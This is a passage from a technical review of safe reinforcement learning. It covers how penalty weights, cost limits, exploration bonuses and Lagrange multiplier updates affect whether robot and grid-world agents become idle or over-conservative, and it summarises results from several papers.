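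In the sweep over target speeds, the robots trained this way exceeded their targets by only 0.01 to 0.05 m/s and used between 90 and 143 W. At 0.5 m/s, the best fixed weight overshot by 0.13 m/s and used 251 W. The new method used less power than the closest-tracking fixed weight at four of the five targets. At the fifth, 0.1 m/s, a fixed weight of 0.001 used 104 W, compared with 127 W for the new method, but fell just short of the target speed. The method combines a speed requirement with a multiplier for each state, so the comparison with fixed weights does not show how much each contributed.

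A speed requirement also helps only if the robot can learn how to move. The Minitaur's reward rose with its forward speed, so the algorithm could learn from even a clumsy lurch. If a robot were rewarded only for reaching a distant goal, raising λ would remove the deterrent to moving but give the robot no information about where to go.

#### Safety as the quantity traded away

The drawback is that the algorithm now maintains task performance at the expense of whatever the cost measures. For the Minitaur, this was mostly electricity. If the cost counted collisions with people, the same formula would allow as many as it took to reach the required speed.

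In the worked example with one decision per episode, suppose the designer requires the robot to succeed in half its episodes. The expert can meet this requirement by attempting the task in about 51% of its episodes, and it fails in about 1% of all episodes. The novice has to attempt the task in every episode, and it fails in half of them. The requirement forces the novice to practise, which is the point of the method, but it also leads to many failures along the way. Those failures may not matter in a simulator, but they would on a street.

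In the Minitaur experiments, Bohez and colleagues took the single policy they had trained for speeds up to 0.5 m/s and set a target of 0.6 m/s. Power more than doubled, from 361 W to 774 W, and the robot was still 0.04 m/s below the target. It had learned to control its speed by changing its stride length, and the longer strides caused collisions that had not occurred at lower speeds.

A designer can instead put the safety-related quantity in the constraint. Bohez and colleagues did this with a real robot arm that had to bring a cube to a target position while keeping the cube visible to a camera 95% of the time. For roughly the first 200 training steps, the arm got better at keeping the cube visible but made little progress toward the target. Once it met the 95% requirement, it began to learn the reaching task, and by about 2,500 steps it had reached the best performance that the constraint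 allowed. This arrangement has no built-in protection against idleness, because the arm could satisfy the visibility requirement without approaching the target. The arm still learned the task in this experiment, where the reward increased smoothly as the cube neared its target.

The method accepts any number of constraints, so a designer could rule out both standing still and reckless running by requiring a minimum speed and a maximum collision rate. If no policy satisfied both requirements, the two multipliers would keep pushing the policy in opposite directions without settling, and the designer would have to decide which requirement to relax.

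Robots trained to meet a required level of performance also tend to do little better than that level. In a simulated humanoid walking task, Bohez and colleagues required an average reward of 0.9 out of 1. The robot averaged 0.903 in the second half of each episode because it could save effort by walking more slowly, while a robot trained without any penalty on effort averaged 0.984. A designer who wants better performance therefore has to set a higher requirement.

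### Caution about an uncertain model

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied a different kind of weight. Their agent learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating actions in that model. Because the model can be wrong, the agent adds a safety margin to every predicted cost. The margin is κ times the model's uncertainty, and the cost with this margin included has to stay below the limit:

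$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(c_t + \kappa\,u_t\big)\right] \le d$$

where $u_t$ measures uncertainty and γ is the discount factor. Raising κ does not subtract anything from the reward. It makes unfamiliar behaviour look more dangerous, so the agent has fewer plans to choose from.

One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that earns reward for forward speed. Speed also counted as the cost, which was limited to 152, half the average cost of an expert trained without constraints.

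| κ | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.1 | 1774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 1092.9 | 111.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| adjusted during training | 1456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

At κ = 10, the runner hardly moved. It used less than 4% of the permitted cost and scored slightly worse than an agent taking random actions, which earned −29.3. Ma and colleagues conclude that setting κ too high often prevents the agent from learning to earn reward.

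Ma and colleagues' planning procedure suggests how this happens. The planner samples 500 sequences of actions and checks which ones meet the cost limit after the margin has been added. If at least 50 do, it keeps the 50 with the highest reward; otherwise, it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost and ignores reward. A large κ makes the second case more likely, and on HalfCheetah the lowest cost means the lowest speed. A runner that stays put also collects little data on running, so the model's uncertainty about running has little chance to fall. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

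The last row of the table shows that the true limit left plenty of room to run. In the version reported there, κ rose after an episode whose cost exceeded the limit and fell after one whose cost was below it. However, the agent at κ = 10 faced a stricter limit than the true one, and the published scores do not show whether any good running policy would have met it. The idle runner was clearly too cautious for the real task, but it may have been doing the best it could under that stricter limit.

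Ma and colleagues also ran the sweep in a small grid world, where they could solve each planning problem exactly. Raising κ from 0 to 0.1 reduced the average return only from 0.50 to 0.45 and cut the average number of unsafe policies per run from about 10 to 0.7. The lack of collapse fits the idea that collapse comes partly from imperfect learning and planning, though the grid-world values of κ were also far smaller. Even with exact solving, the problem can have no solution if κ is too high, so Ma and colleagues choose their starting value by halving κ from a high number, such as 10, until a solution exists.

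The second large test, a top-down car-racing game, had a cost limit of zero for skidding. At κ = 10 the agent's return was 1.0, compared with 21.7 when κ changed during training. An agent trained with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier ended up parked, with a return of −3.2. It was also the only trained agent in the comparison that met the limit, with an average cost of exactly zero at the end of training.

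### Side effects in a grid game

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that vary the penalty in SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent has to complete a task and loses points for side effects on other patterns. Each of the three tasks gave a different result.

In the first task, the agent removes patterns. Small penalties all gave similar results, with high reward. Above a penalty weight of about 0.35, reward dropped quickly and side effects soon fell almost to zero. The article reports that no intermediate weight gave a useful compromise, since safety improved only after performance had fallen, and in between both were worse.

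An abrupt change is to be expected, since the best policy can switch from attempting the task to idling at the break-even penalty. The range of penalties where reward and side effects both got worse is more informative. Suppose policy A is best at a light penalty and policy B is best at a heavier one. If B earns less reward than A, it must also cause fewer side effects, because otherwise A would score higher than B at the heavier penalty too. An agent that loses reward without becoming safer as the penalty rises has therefore not found the best policy for its penalty, provided that the penalty in training counts the same side effects as the evaluation. This check doesn't require a skilled agent for comparison.

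In the second task, the agent must create patterns in a crowded area. The overall score awards 75 points for each unit of task reward and subtracts 200 for each unit of side effects. Every agent in the sweep scored lower than a dummy that did nothing, so even the heavier penalties did not get the agents to stay idle. Weights & Biases remarks that a safe agent may need to leave this task half finished.

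The third task, navigation, offered one route through robust patterns and another through fragile ones. Heavier penalties tended to reduce the damage, but it stayed substantial, and no agent reliably learned to take the robust route. Heavier penalties failed to make the agents safe here because the agents did not learn to distinguish the two kinds of pattern. Inaction is only one way an agent can respond badly to a heavy penalty.

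### The shape of the penalty

More recent work has studied the shape of a penalty rather than its size. In *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) repeat the warning that an excessive penalty leads to a conservative policy that fails to explore. They compared their method with several others, including one that uses a *barrier*, a penalty that grows without bound as the agent approaches the cost limit from the safe side. In simulated navigation tasks, with three seeds each, they found that the barrier method tended to produce conservative policies. They did not test a range of fixed penalty weights, so their results do not directly confirm the earlier ones.

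Gao and colleagues' own penalty applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. In the worked example, suppose the designer penalises only the part of the expected cost above *d* = 0.01. For any weight above 490, the expert then does best by attempting exactly half its episodes. A weight of 1,000 on every failure made idling optimal, but the same weight on the excess does not, because attempts within the limit incur no penalty. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that a linear penalty on the excess has the same solution as the constrained problem once its weight is above a finite value.

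The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy at each weight, which the agents in the earlier sweeps failed to do. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the new method earned more reward within the limit than its rivals on the harder navigation tasks. They also trained it with several cost limits, a kind of sweep that Mani and colleagues have run too, and reported that it met each limit while performing well. These tests compare whole algorithms, so they show that the method works better but not whether the shape of the penalty is the reason.

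### Whether a better policy was within reach

A sweep over penalty weights shows where training ended at each weight, but cannot by itself show whether training could have ended somewhere better. When the Minitaur robot switched from running to standing, it gave up speed but saved a great deal of power, so it passes the check that the SafeLife agents failed. Standing could have been optimal based on the sweep alone, and only the moderate walk produced by a different training method showed that it was not.

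Even if a better policy exists, the original algorithm might not have been able to find it. With more training or exploration, the Minitaur might have learned to walk, or it might have kept standing still. An informative experiment, which Bohez and colleagues did not run, would be to take the robot that already walks at 0.55 m/s and continue its training with a fixed weight of 0.003. If it kept walking, the difficulty would be in getting from standing to walking. If it went back to standing, the score calculated from average speed and power would be missing something, such as the collision penalty.

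The gaps between the tested weights were also large. The ant's penalty went from 1 to 5, the Minitaur's from 0.001 to 0.003, and Ma and colleagues' κ from 1 to 10. A useful setting may lie in any of these gaps. All of these runs also kept the weight fixed throughout training, so any agent that faced a heavy penalty once it was skilled had faced the same penalty as a beginner. Separating the effects of the two requires experiments that change the penalty during training.

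## Experiments on early penalties and on exploration

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that penalties early in training make agents over-conservative, so the agents miss better policies. In their first experiment, they kept the penalty the same and changed the information the agents received, so the agents had the same objective and differed only in how easily they could learn.

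### An agent that paces near its starting point

The experiment used Island Navigation, a grid world in which an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal without stepping into the water. Only reaching the goal earns a reward. Stepping into the water brings a heavy penalty and ends the episode. The agent can move up, down, left or right but cannot stay where it is, and the episode stops after 100 steps if the agent has reached neither the goal nor the water. To keep the agent from memorising a single route, the researchers made four versions of the island and picked one at random for each episode.

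Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the *Q-value* of each action in each state. The Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. Apart from some exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. One DQN received only an image of the whole grid, while another also received the distance from its cell to the nearest water.

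Both DQNs explored widely at first. The DQN that had only the image soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. This kept it out of the water, but it did not reach the goal consistently. Its Q-values were low everywhere, even for cells well away from the water. The DQN that also had the distance learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for cells three steps away. It explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

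The second agent earned more under the same rewards and penalties, so pacing near the start was not the best policy. The experiment with the simulated ant had no such comparison. The image shows the whole island, so the first agent could in principle have worked out the distances itself. However, Mani and colleagues did not vary the penalty in this experiment, so it does not show how much the size of the penalty mattered.

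Uniformly low values tend to persist because an agent that stays near the start collects no data that could raise its estimates for the rest of the island. A neural network also generalises, so a penalty in one cell can lower the estimates for similar-looking cells. This is probably how failures at the shore lowered the values of cells inland.

### Primacy bias and network resets

Mani and colleagues attribute the pacing to *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of an agent's early experience on its later learning, an idea they take from a 2022 paper by Nikishin and colleagues. In a safety-critical task, an untrained agent fails often, so its early data contain many penalties. As the network fits these data, the agent explores less, and its later data cover too narrow a region to correct the early estimates.

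Primacy bias implies that early estimates are hard to undo, so erasing them should help. The vanishing gradient described in the theory section is a different explanation, because it would stop a novice from learning even if early experience had no special influence on the network.

Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting the agent to counter primacy bias. When Mani and colleagues tried resets with a DQN, the agent failed significantly more often during training, and its performance did not improve significantly. This counts against primacy bias as the whole explanation. After a reset, the agent is a novice again and faces the same penalty. In the worked example, a novice facing a penalty of 100 does best to idle, regardless of what it remembers. A reset also erases what the network has learned about avoiding danger, so the agent has to relearn it by failing.

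A more direct test, which Mani and colleagues did not run, would expose two agents to the same failures, one early in training and the other late.

The influence of early failures can fade. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied DQNs that forgot their failures. In one of their games, a player on a slope earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The DQN quickly learned to turn back before the edge. Falls then became rare in its training data, the network forgot them, and the agent went over the edge again. This cycle repeated for as long as training continued.

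The rewards may explain why one agent forgot the danger and the other stayed away from it. On the slope, reward rises all the way to the edge, so an agent that forgets the danger climbs back towards it. On the island, an agent that has never reached the goal has received no reward, so it has no incentive to leave the start even if the early penalties fade.

### A robot hand that does not move

Mani and colleagues also produced an idle policy by lowering a cost limit. In their task, AdroitHandPen, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must turn a pen to a target orientation. The reward depends on how closely the pen's current position matches the target. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, so the cost limit *d* is the highest permitted probability of a drop.

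They trained the hand with CPO, the algorithm introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, at several cost limits. At lower limits, the hand dropped the pen less often but performed the task worse. At *d* = 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and did not move.

CPO tries to satisfy the limit at every update. An untrained hand presumably drops the pen far more often than once in a hundred episodes, so the early updates would mainly reduce drops, and keeping still is an easy way to do that.

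Mani and colleagues call the motionless hand a local optimum. They did not show that a moving hand could meet the limit, but the worked example supports their description. Any positive limit allows some attempts, even if the failure rate is high. For example, the hand could turn the pen only when the target is close to the starting orientation. If this earns more than keeping still, then keeping still is not the best permitted policy.

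Mani and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 for their main experiments with the hand and with simulated walking robots, because agents trained at a limit of zero learned nothing about the task. A limit of 0.1 permits a drop in one episode out of ten. This was a sensible choice for comparing algorithms, but the published scores therefore come from a setting chosen to avoid extreme caution.

### Adding the distance to danger to the agent's input

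In most tasks nobody can tell the agent how far away the danger is, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to estimate it. After each episode, they label every state with δ, the number of actions the agent took before it reached an unsafe state. If a car collides at step 50, the state at step 47 gets the label 3. If an episode contains no unsafe state, all its states get the maximum label, H. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps from 1 to H, and training minimises

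$$L(s) = -\log S_{\delta}(s)$$

where $S_t(s)$ is the predicted probability that an unsafe state is *t* steps away. In practice the method groups the steps into bins of four and uses an H of 40 or 80. The agent then receives the whole distribution alongside its ordinary observation.

This method leaves the reward, the cost and the limit unchanged, so if idling is the best policy, idling remains the best policy. It can only help the agent tell dangerous states from safe ones sooner.

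Lipton and colleagues had earlier used a similar prediction as a penalty. They trained a second network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the value the DQN was learning. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, every early episode lasted fewer than 20 steps, so with a 20-step window the network classified every state as dangerous, and training diverged. They solved this with a simple penalty curriculum, raising the penalty's weight from zero over a million steps. Mani and colleagues' agent can learn to ignore a poor danger estimate, because it receives the estimate only as an input.

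The table gives their results with CPO on three tasks. SafeMetaDrive is a driving simulator with traffic, and PointGoal1 is a navigation task from the suite by Ray and colleagues.

| Measure | CPO | CPO with the danger estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AdroitHandPen, return | 4154 ± 1798 | 7176 ± 1392 |
| AdroitHandPen, drops during training | 6667 ± 363 | 4797 ± 931 |
| SafeMetaDrive, success rate | 0.088 ± 0.1 | 0.47 ± 0.34 |
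| SafeMetaDrive, total cost during training | 2715 ± 366 | 1997 ± 151 |
| PointGoal1, return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 |
| PointGoal1, cost per 100 steps of training | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |

These results are averages over five random seeds. The paper does not define the ± values. If they are standard deviations across seeds, the gain in driving success is about 2.4 standard errors and the gain in PointGoal1 return is about 3. Mani and colleagues also tested three other algorithms and a fourth task. In all 16 combinations of algorithm and task, the danger estimate raised the average return or success rate and lowered the average cost or number of failures during training, although many of the ± ranges overlap.

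The results are better evidence that the danger estimate makes learning faster and safer than that it prevents inaction. The PointGoal1 robot was already earning reward without it. The CPO car finished fewer than one drive in ten, but it also accumulated more cost during training than the improved car. That total doesn't show whether the CPO car ended up parked or just drove badly. Mani and colleagues repeated the comparison under stricter safety settings on AdroitHandPen and a simulated walking task. All agents performed worse as the settings tightened, and the danger estimate helped more.

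In further tests, a single number for the expected likelihood of reaching an unsafe state under the current policy did not help, because CPO already estimates expected cost. A distribution trained only on the current policy's episodes helped somewhat, and the full method, which also learns from other recent policies, did best. This may be because a cautious agent stops visiting much of its environment, while the stored episodes still contain information about those areas. The gain was larger when the agent saw camera images instead of distance readings. With images, CPO's return on PointGoal1 was 2.54 without the estimate and 8.13 with it.

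The danger estimate has to be learned from failures, and the improved hand still dropped the pen almost 4,800 times. Some of this learning could happen on another task, since an estimate trained on a button-pressing task also sped up learning on PointGoal1.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles distant dangers poorly. The start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state is very risky, but the model would rate it as safe because the unsafe state is many steps away. The method also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, and the authors note that real harm is more complicated.

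### How large an exploration bonus has to be

In the worked example, the novice needs an exploration bonus of more than 45 points per attempt when the penalty is 100. The bonus can shrink as the agent improves. At a failure rate *p*, it has to exceed

$$B_{\min} = pP - (1-p)R = 110p - 10$$

The bonus needed is 23 points at a failure rate of 30% and 1 point at 10%. The designer can withdraw it once the failure rate falls below about 9%.

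Lowering the penalty to just under 10 would also get the novice to attempt the task, but it would weaken the incentive to improve. The bonus makes up for the loss from attempting without reducing the difference between success and failure, because the agent receives it in both cases. The slope of the return with respect to the failure rate therefore stays at −110*q*, where *q* is the probability of an attempt. With a penalty of 10 and no bonus, the slope is only −20*q*.

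The designer seldom knows the failure rate in advance, so they need a rule for shrinking the bonus. A *count-based* bonus shrinks with the number of times the agent has tried something, usually in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Suppose the novice's failure rate falls in a straight line from 50% to 9% over 300 attempts. To stay above the minimum throughout, a count-based bonus must start at about 300 points, three times the penalty. By the hundredth attempt it falls to 30, which barely meets the minimum. A bonus starting at 50 would fall to 25 by the fourth attempt, and the novice would go back to idling.

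*Curiosity* bonuses, which reward an agent for discovering something new, have a related weakness. Once the agent has accurately measured its own poor performance, further attempts reveal little that is new, so the bonus stops rewarding them, even though the agent may still need hundreds more to become skilled.

Under a cost limit, a bonus cannot buy unlimited attempts. With *d* = 0.01, the novice may attempt one episode in fifty however large the bonus is. If the designer adds the bonus to the reward, the optimal Lagrange multiplier rises to offset it:

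$$\lambda^* = \frac{R(1-p) + B}{p}$$

For the novice, a bonus of 46 raises this from 10 to 102. The bonus can still help an agent that attempts less often than the limit allows, as an idle agent does.

### Optimism in a maze with a guard

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested a form of exploration bonus on agents that have to limit their worst-case cost. In their GuardedMaze, two paths lead to the goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long path always has a cost of 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5.

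With a guard present 15% of the time, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which an ordinary cost limit of 5 would permit, but in the worst 5% of episodes its cost is 20. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long path. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, a standard risk-averse algorithm, often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so did not explore it enough to correct the mistake.

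Taking neither path was a failure of learning, because the long path scores higher and stays within the cost limit. The agent loses 1 point for each of the first 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal, so it scores about −32 if it never reaches the goal and at least −16 if it takes the long path. McCarthy and colleagues also placed a bonus of 1 point in a corner cell, because agents in early experiments had got stuck there without exploring the long path enough. They do not say whether the agent could collect this bonus repeatedly. If it could, waiting in the corner would score higher than reaching the goal, so taking neither path was clearly a failure only if the bonus is paid once.

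Their method, ORAC, trains several networks to estimate the same reward and cost. Where the networks disagree, the agent is uncertain, and ORAC uses the more favourable end of the range:

$$\hat{Q}_R = \mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R, \qquad \hat{Q}_C = \mu_C - \beta_C\,\sigma_C$$

Here μ is the average of the estimates, σ their spread, and β the degree of optimism. For cost, the method applies the formula across the range of possible outcomes and then averages the worst ones, so it remains averse to the guard. At each step, ORAC shifts the agent's action towards a higher value of

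$$\hat{Q}_R - \bar{\lambda}\,\hat{Q}_C, \qquad \bar{\lambda} = \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat{Q}_C)\big)$$

The weight on cost falls when the optimistic cost estimate is below the limit and rises when it is above. The long path is unfamiliar at first, so its cost estimates vary. The optimistic estimate is therefore low enough for the agent to try the path. ORAC uses these optimistic values only to collect data. It trains the final policy with the standard risk-averse method, and the shift in the agent's actions shrinks to zero by the end of training.

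| Chance of a guard | Risk-averse agent: runs that found the long path | ORAC: runs that found the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With only ten runs each, either difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives *p*-values of about 0.09 and 0.07), but both favour optimism. McCarthy and colleagues also report that when the guard was present 15% of the time, ORAC converged in 230,000 steps on average, compared with 308,000 for the standard agent. These averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without its four failures, the standard agent averages about 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC, so optimism made success more likely at that setting but did not make successful runs quicker.

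The gains were smaller in tasks where the standard agent did not get stuck. On PointGoal1, with a limit on the average cost of the worst half of episodes, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 and the standard agent 33.8, at nearly the same cost. In a simulation of a building's energy supply, ORAC improved the reward from −1,418 to −1,299, with costs slightly higher but still within the limit.

In GuardedMaze the agent already knows how to move along the path and only has to find it. A robot learning to walk has to develop a skill, and, as the worked example shows, it would lose the bonus once it was certain about its current ability, before it had finished practising. McCarthy and colleagues' experiments do not test that situation.

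### Exploring outwards from a safe policy

ORAC is optimistic about both reward and cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a safe policy from a simulator or recorded data and hands control back to it whenever exploration might break the limit. Before each action $a_t$, it checks whether

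$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the safe policy. Uncertainty about the environment raises this estimate. If the total stays below *d*, the agent takes the exploratory action; otherwise the safe policy takes over.

S-OPS, the method from the theory section, chooses between a safe and an exploratory policy before each episode. SOOPER can switch during an episode, so it can explore until the remaining cost allowance runs low. Switching mid-episode works only if the safe policy can recover from wherever exploration has taken the agent. For example, staying still is safe for a parked car, but braking may not help once the car is sliding towards a wall.

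SOOPER plans in a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends when the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the safe policy would earn from there. The agent therefore gains from avoiding the handover only if it can earn more by continuing to act itself. The method also adds an exploration bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. This bonus draws the agent to states where more data could show that other policies are also safe, and it shrinks as the model improves.

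In five simulated tasks with five seeds each, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It performed at least as well as the other methods that stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy without exceeding the limit.

The starting policies in these experiments could already do part of the task. An idle policy could serve as the safe policy if idling had no cost, but the agent would then start with no driving experience and an uncertain model. The pessimistic cost estimate might then keep it from moving. Wendl and colleagues prove that the method eventually approaches the best permitted policy, but the proof assumes smooth dynamics and a well-calibrated model.

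Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exploration bonus with a constraint, because a bonus needs careful tuning. In each episode, the expected total of the model's uncertainty about the states and actions the policy visits must reach a set minimum. If the policy that looks best already meets this requirement, the agent follows it without extra exploration. A robot that has been standing still for some time learns little more by continuing, so an idle policy would eventually fail the requirement. The constraint resembles Bohez and colleagues' minimum speed, but it requires the agent to gather information instead of moving fast.

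Exploration stops once no safe policy can meet the requirement. In a pendulum task with five seeds, the method learned faster than one that only explored for its first three or five episodes.

### Whether exploration causes more violations

One objection to these remedies is that they improve task performance but cause more accidents during training. This is largely true in comparison with an agent that idles from the start. In the worked example, a novice whose failure rate falls steadily from 50% to 9% over 300 attempts fails about 89 times, while an idle agent never fails. An exploration bonus offsets the penalties for these failures but does not prevent them.

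A cost limit can spread the failures over more episodes. At *d* = 0.01, an agent that knew its own failure rate could make those 300 attempts over about 8,900 episodes and keep the expected cost of each episode within the limit. The total number of failures would be the same. To reduce it, the agent would have to learn faster from each failure or do some of its learning in a simulator.

Mani and colleagues tried resets as a form of exploration, but these caused more failures without a significant gain in performance. Their danger estimate improved performance with fewer failures than the original algorithms.

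McCarthy and colleagues leave the question open for ORAC. They state that it aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration. Their graphs show the cost of test episodes at intervals during training, not the violations the agent committed while exploring. In one navigation task, ORAC had lower test costs than the standard agent early in training, but the tested policy did not include the optimistic shift used for exploration.

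Vignola and colleagues tested a method that samples several plausible models of the environment and requires the policy to meet the cost limit in all of them. They compared it with a version that applied the limit only to the average model. In two simulated swing-up tasks with five seeds each, the full method stayed within the limit throughout training, while the average-model version exceeded it in both. On a real race car, with three seeds, the average-model version again had higher costs during training. An agent can therefore explore for reward without exceeding its cost limit if it is cautious about costs it does not yet know and starts with enough knowledge to identify a safe policy.

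In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) go further and try to exclude unsafe states from training altogether. Their agent learns from the actions of a separate behaviour policy, which they assume stays within a safe region. The agent never receives an early penalty for entering an unsafe state, but it has no direct evidence of which states are dangerous. In a small grid world, an ordinary Q-learning agent trained this way overestimated the value of cells near the hazards. Lim and colleagues correct for this by keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy.

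If the behaviour policy seldom attempts the task, the agent has little to learn from, and the correction keeps it close to idling. Lim and colleagues therefore require a behaviour policy that varies its actions. In most of their pole-balancing tests, the agent learned well from an imperfect behaviour policy. In a version with continuous actions, they had to estimate that policy from recorded data. The estimate was poor, and the agent became over-conservative and scored low.

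## Experiments on how the Lagrange multiplier moves

Most of the experiments so far kept the penalty weight fixed during training. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, whether a phase of heavy penalties leads to lasting inaction depends on how quickly λ falls once the agent becomes safe.

### One cycle of the multiplier

The standard update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

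where $J_C$ is the cost per episode in the latest batch of training data, *d* is the cost limit and η is the step size.

The novice in the worked example earns 10 points for a success and fails half its attempts. Suppose *d* = 0.01, η = 1, λ starts at 0, and the novice attempts the task in every episode. Its cost is 0.5, so λ rises by 0.49 per update and passes the novice's break-even penalty of 10 at the 21st update. Idling then scores better than attempting, and the policy starts to attempt the task less often. But each update changes the policy only a little, so λ keeps rising. If the shift to idling takes the equivalent of ten more updates at full cost, λ rises by another 4.9.

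An idle novice has a cost of 0, so λ now falls by 0.01 per update. It cannot fall faster, because cost cannot be negative. One update during the violation therefore takes 49 idle updates to undo, and the ten extra updates take 490. In general the number is

$$\frac{J_C - d}{d}$$

The step size cancels out, so changing η does not remove the asymmetry.

When λ drops below 10, attempts are worthwhile again. But the idle policy changes slowly because it makes so few attempts, and λ keeps falling in the meantime. Once attempts become common, the cost jumps and the cycle starts again, with an agent that has had little practice in between.

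If λ ends a cycle at the value where it started, without reaching zero, its rises and falls have cancelled out, so the average cost over the cycle equals *d*. For the novice, that again means attempting one episode in fifty. If λ fell faster, the novice would get more practice, but the average cost during training would exceed the limit.

With *d* = 0, the multiplier can never fall. This may explain why the racing car that Ma and colleagues trained with an ordinary multiplier ended up parked, although its final score does not show how λ changed during training.

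The asymmetry is much milder at typical benchmark limits. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 75, two idle updates reverse the multiplier's increase from one violating update. Most of the experiments below used limits between 25 and 200, so they provide little evidence about multipliers that take hundreds of updates to recover.

### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) analysed the multiplier λ as a controller, like a thermostat. The standard update adds up all past violations, a method called *integral control*. λ therefore keeps growing while the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost falls back to it. If the cost swings up and down regularly, λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind. The penalty is heaviest when the agent has just become safe, which pushes the agent to be more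 cautious than the limit requires.

The swings come from the equations themselves. Write *x* for the policy's parameters, *f* for the negative of the return and *g* for the excess of cost over the limit. Policy and multiplier then change at the rates

$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha g$$

where α is the multiplier's step size in continuous time. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

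$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back to the limit, and the matrix *A*, which depends on the curvature of *f* and *g*, acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy overshoots the limit and swings back and forth. The result dates to Platt and Barr in 1988. It assumes an equality constraint (*g* = 0) and exact gradients, so it is only a guide to how a real agent will behave.

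### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ = $J_C$ − *d* is the current excess, *I* is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer chooses the three weights, called *gains*. The rule reduces to the standard multiplier when $K_P$ = $K_D$ = 0.

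The *integral* term maintains a penalty even when the excess is zero, which the agent needs to stay at the limit. The *proportional* term reacts immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. In the equation above, it adds friction, which damps the swings. The *derivative* term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, so it can prevent the first overshoot.

When the novice stops attempting the task, the proportional part of its penalty drops from 0.49$K_P$ to slightly below zero in a single update. The integral part still needs 49 idle updates to undo one update of violation, but it will have grown less if the proportional term has cut the violation short. The derivative term may hinder recovery, because cost also rises when an idle agent returns to its task. Stooke and colleagues came close to testing this when they raised the cost limit partway through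 training, from 10 to 35 in one task and from 50 to 100 in another. With derivative control, the cost rose towards the new limit more gradually. They considered this an advantage because it gives a human supervisor time to step in.

Their main experiments used four Safety Gym tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. The cost limit was 25 for a simple point robot and 50 for a car. For Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, it was 50 in one task and usually 200 in another. They varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude, with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting.

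The standard multiplier produced swings, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most environments. In the task where Doggo walks to a goal, raising $K_I$ made the swings smaller and faster until they vanished, but large values also lowered the return. Adding proportional control reduced most swings to the noise level for $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for $K_I$ below 0.1. Proportional control also reduced the total violation over training in all four tasks, across a wide range of $K_I$.

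*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and a standard one, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a car drives to a goal, the cars trained with each multiplier both earned an average reward of 2.91, close to the 2.96 of a car trained without any constraint. The PID car had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its cost was at least 83 in the worst 1% of episodes, against 64 for the standard car.

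### Whether return falls while the multiplier is high

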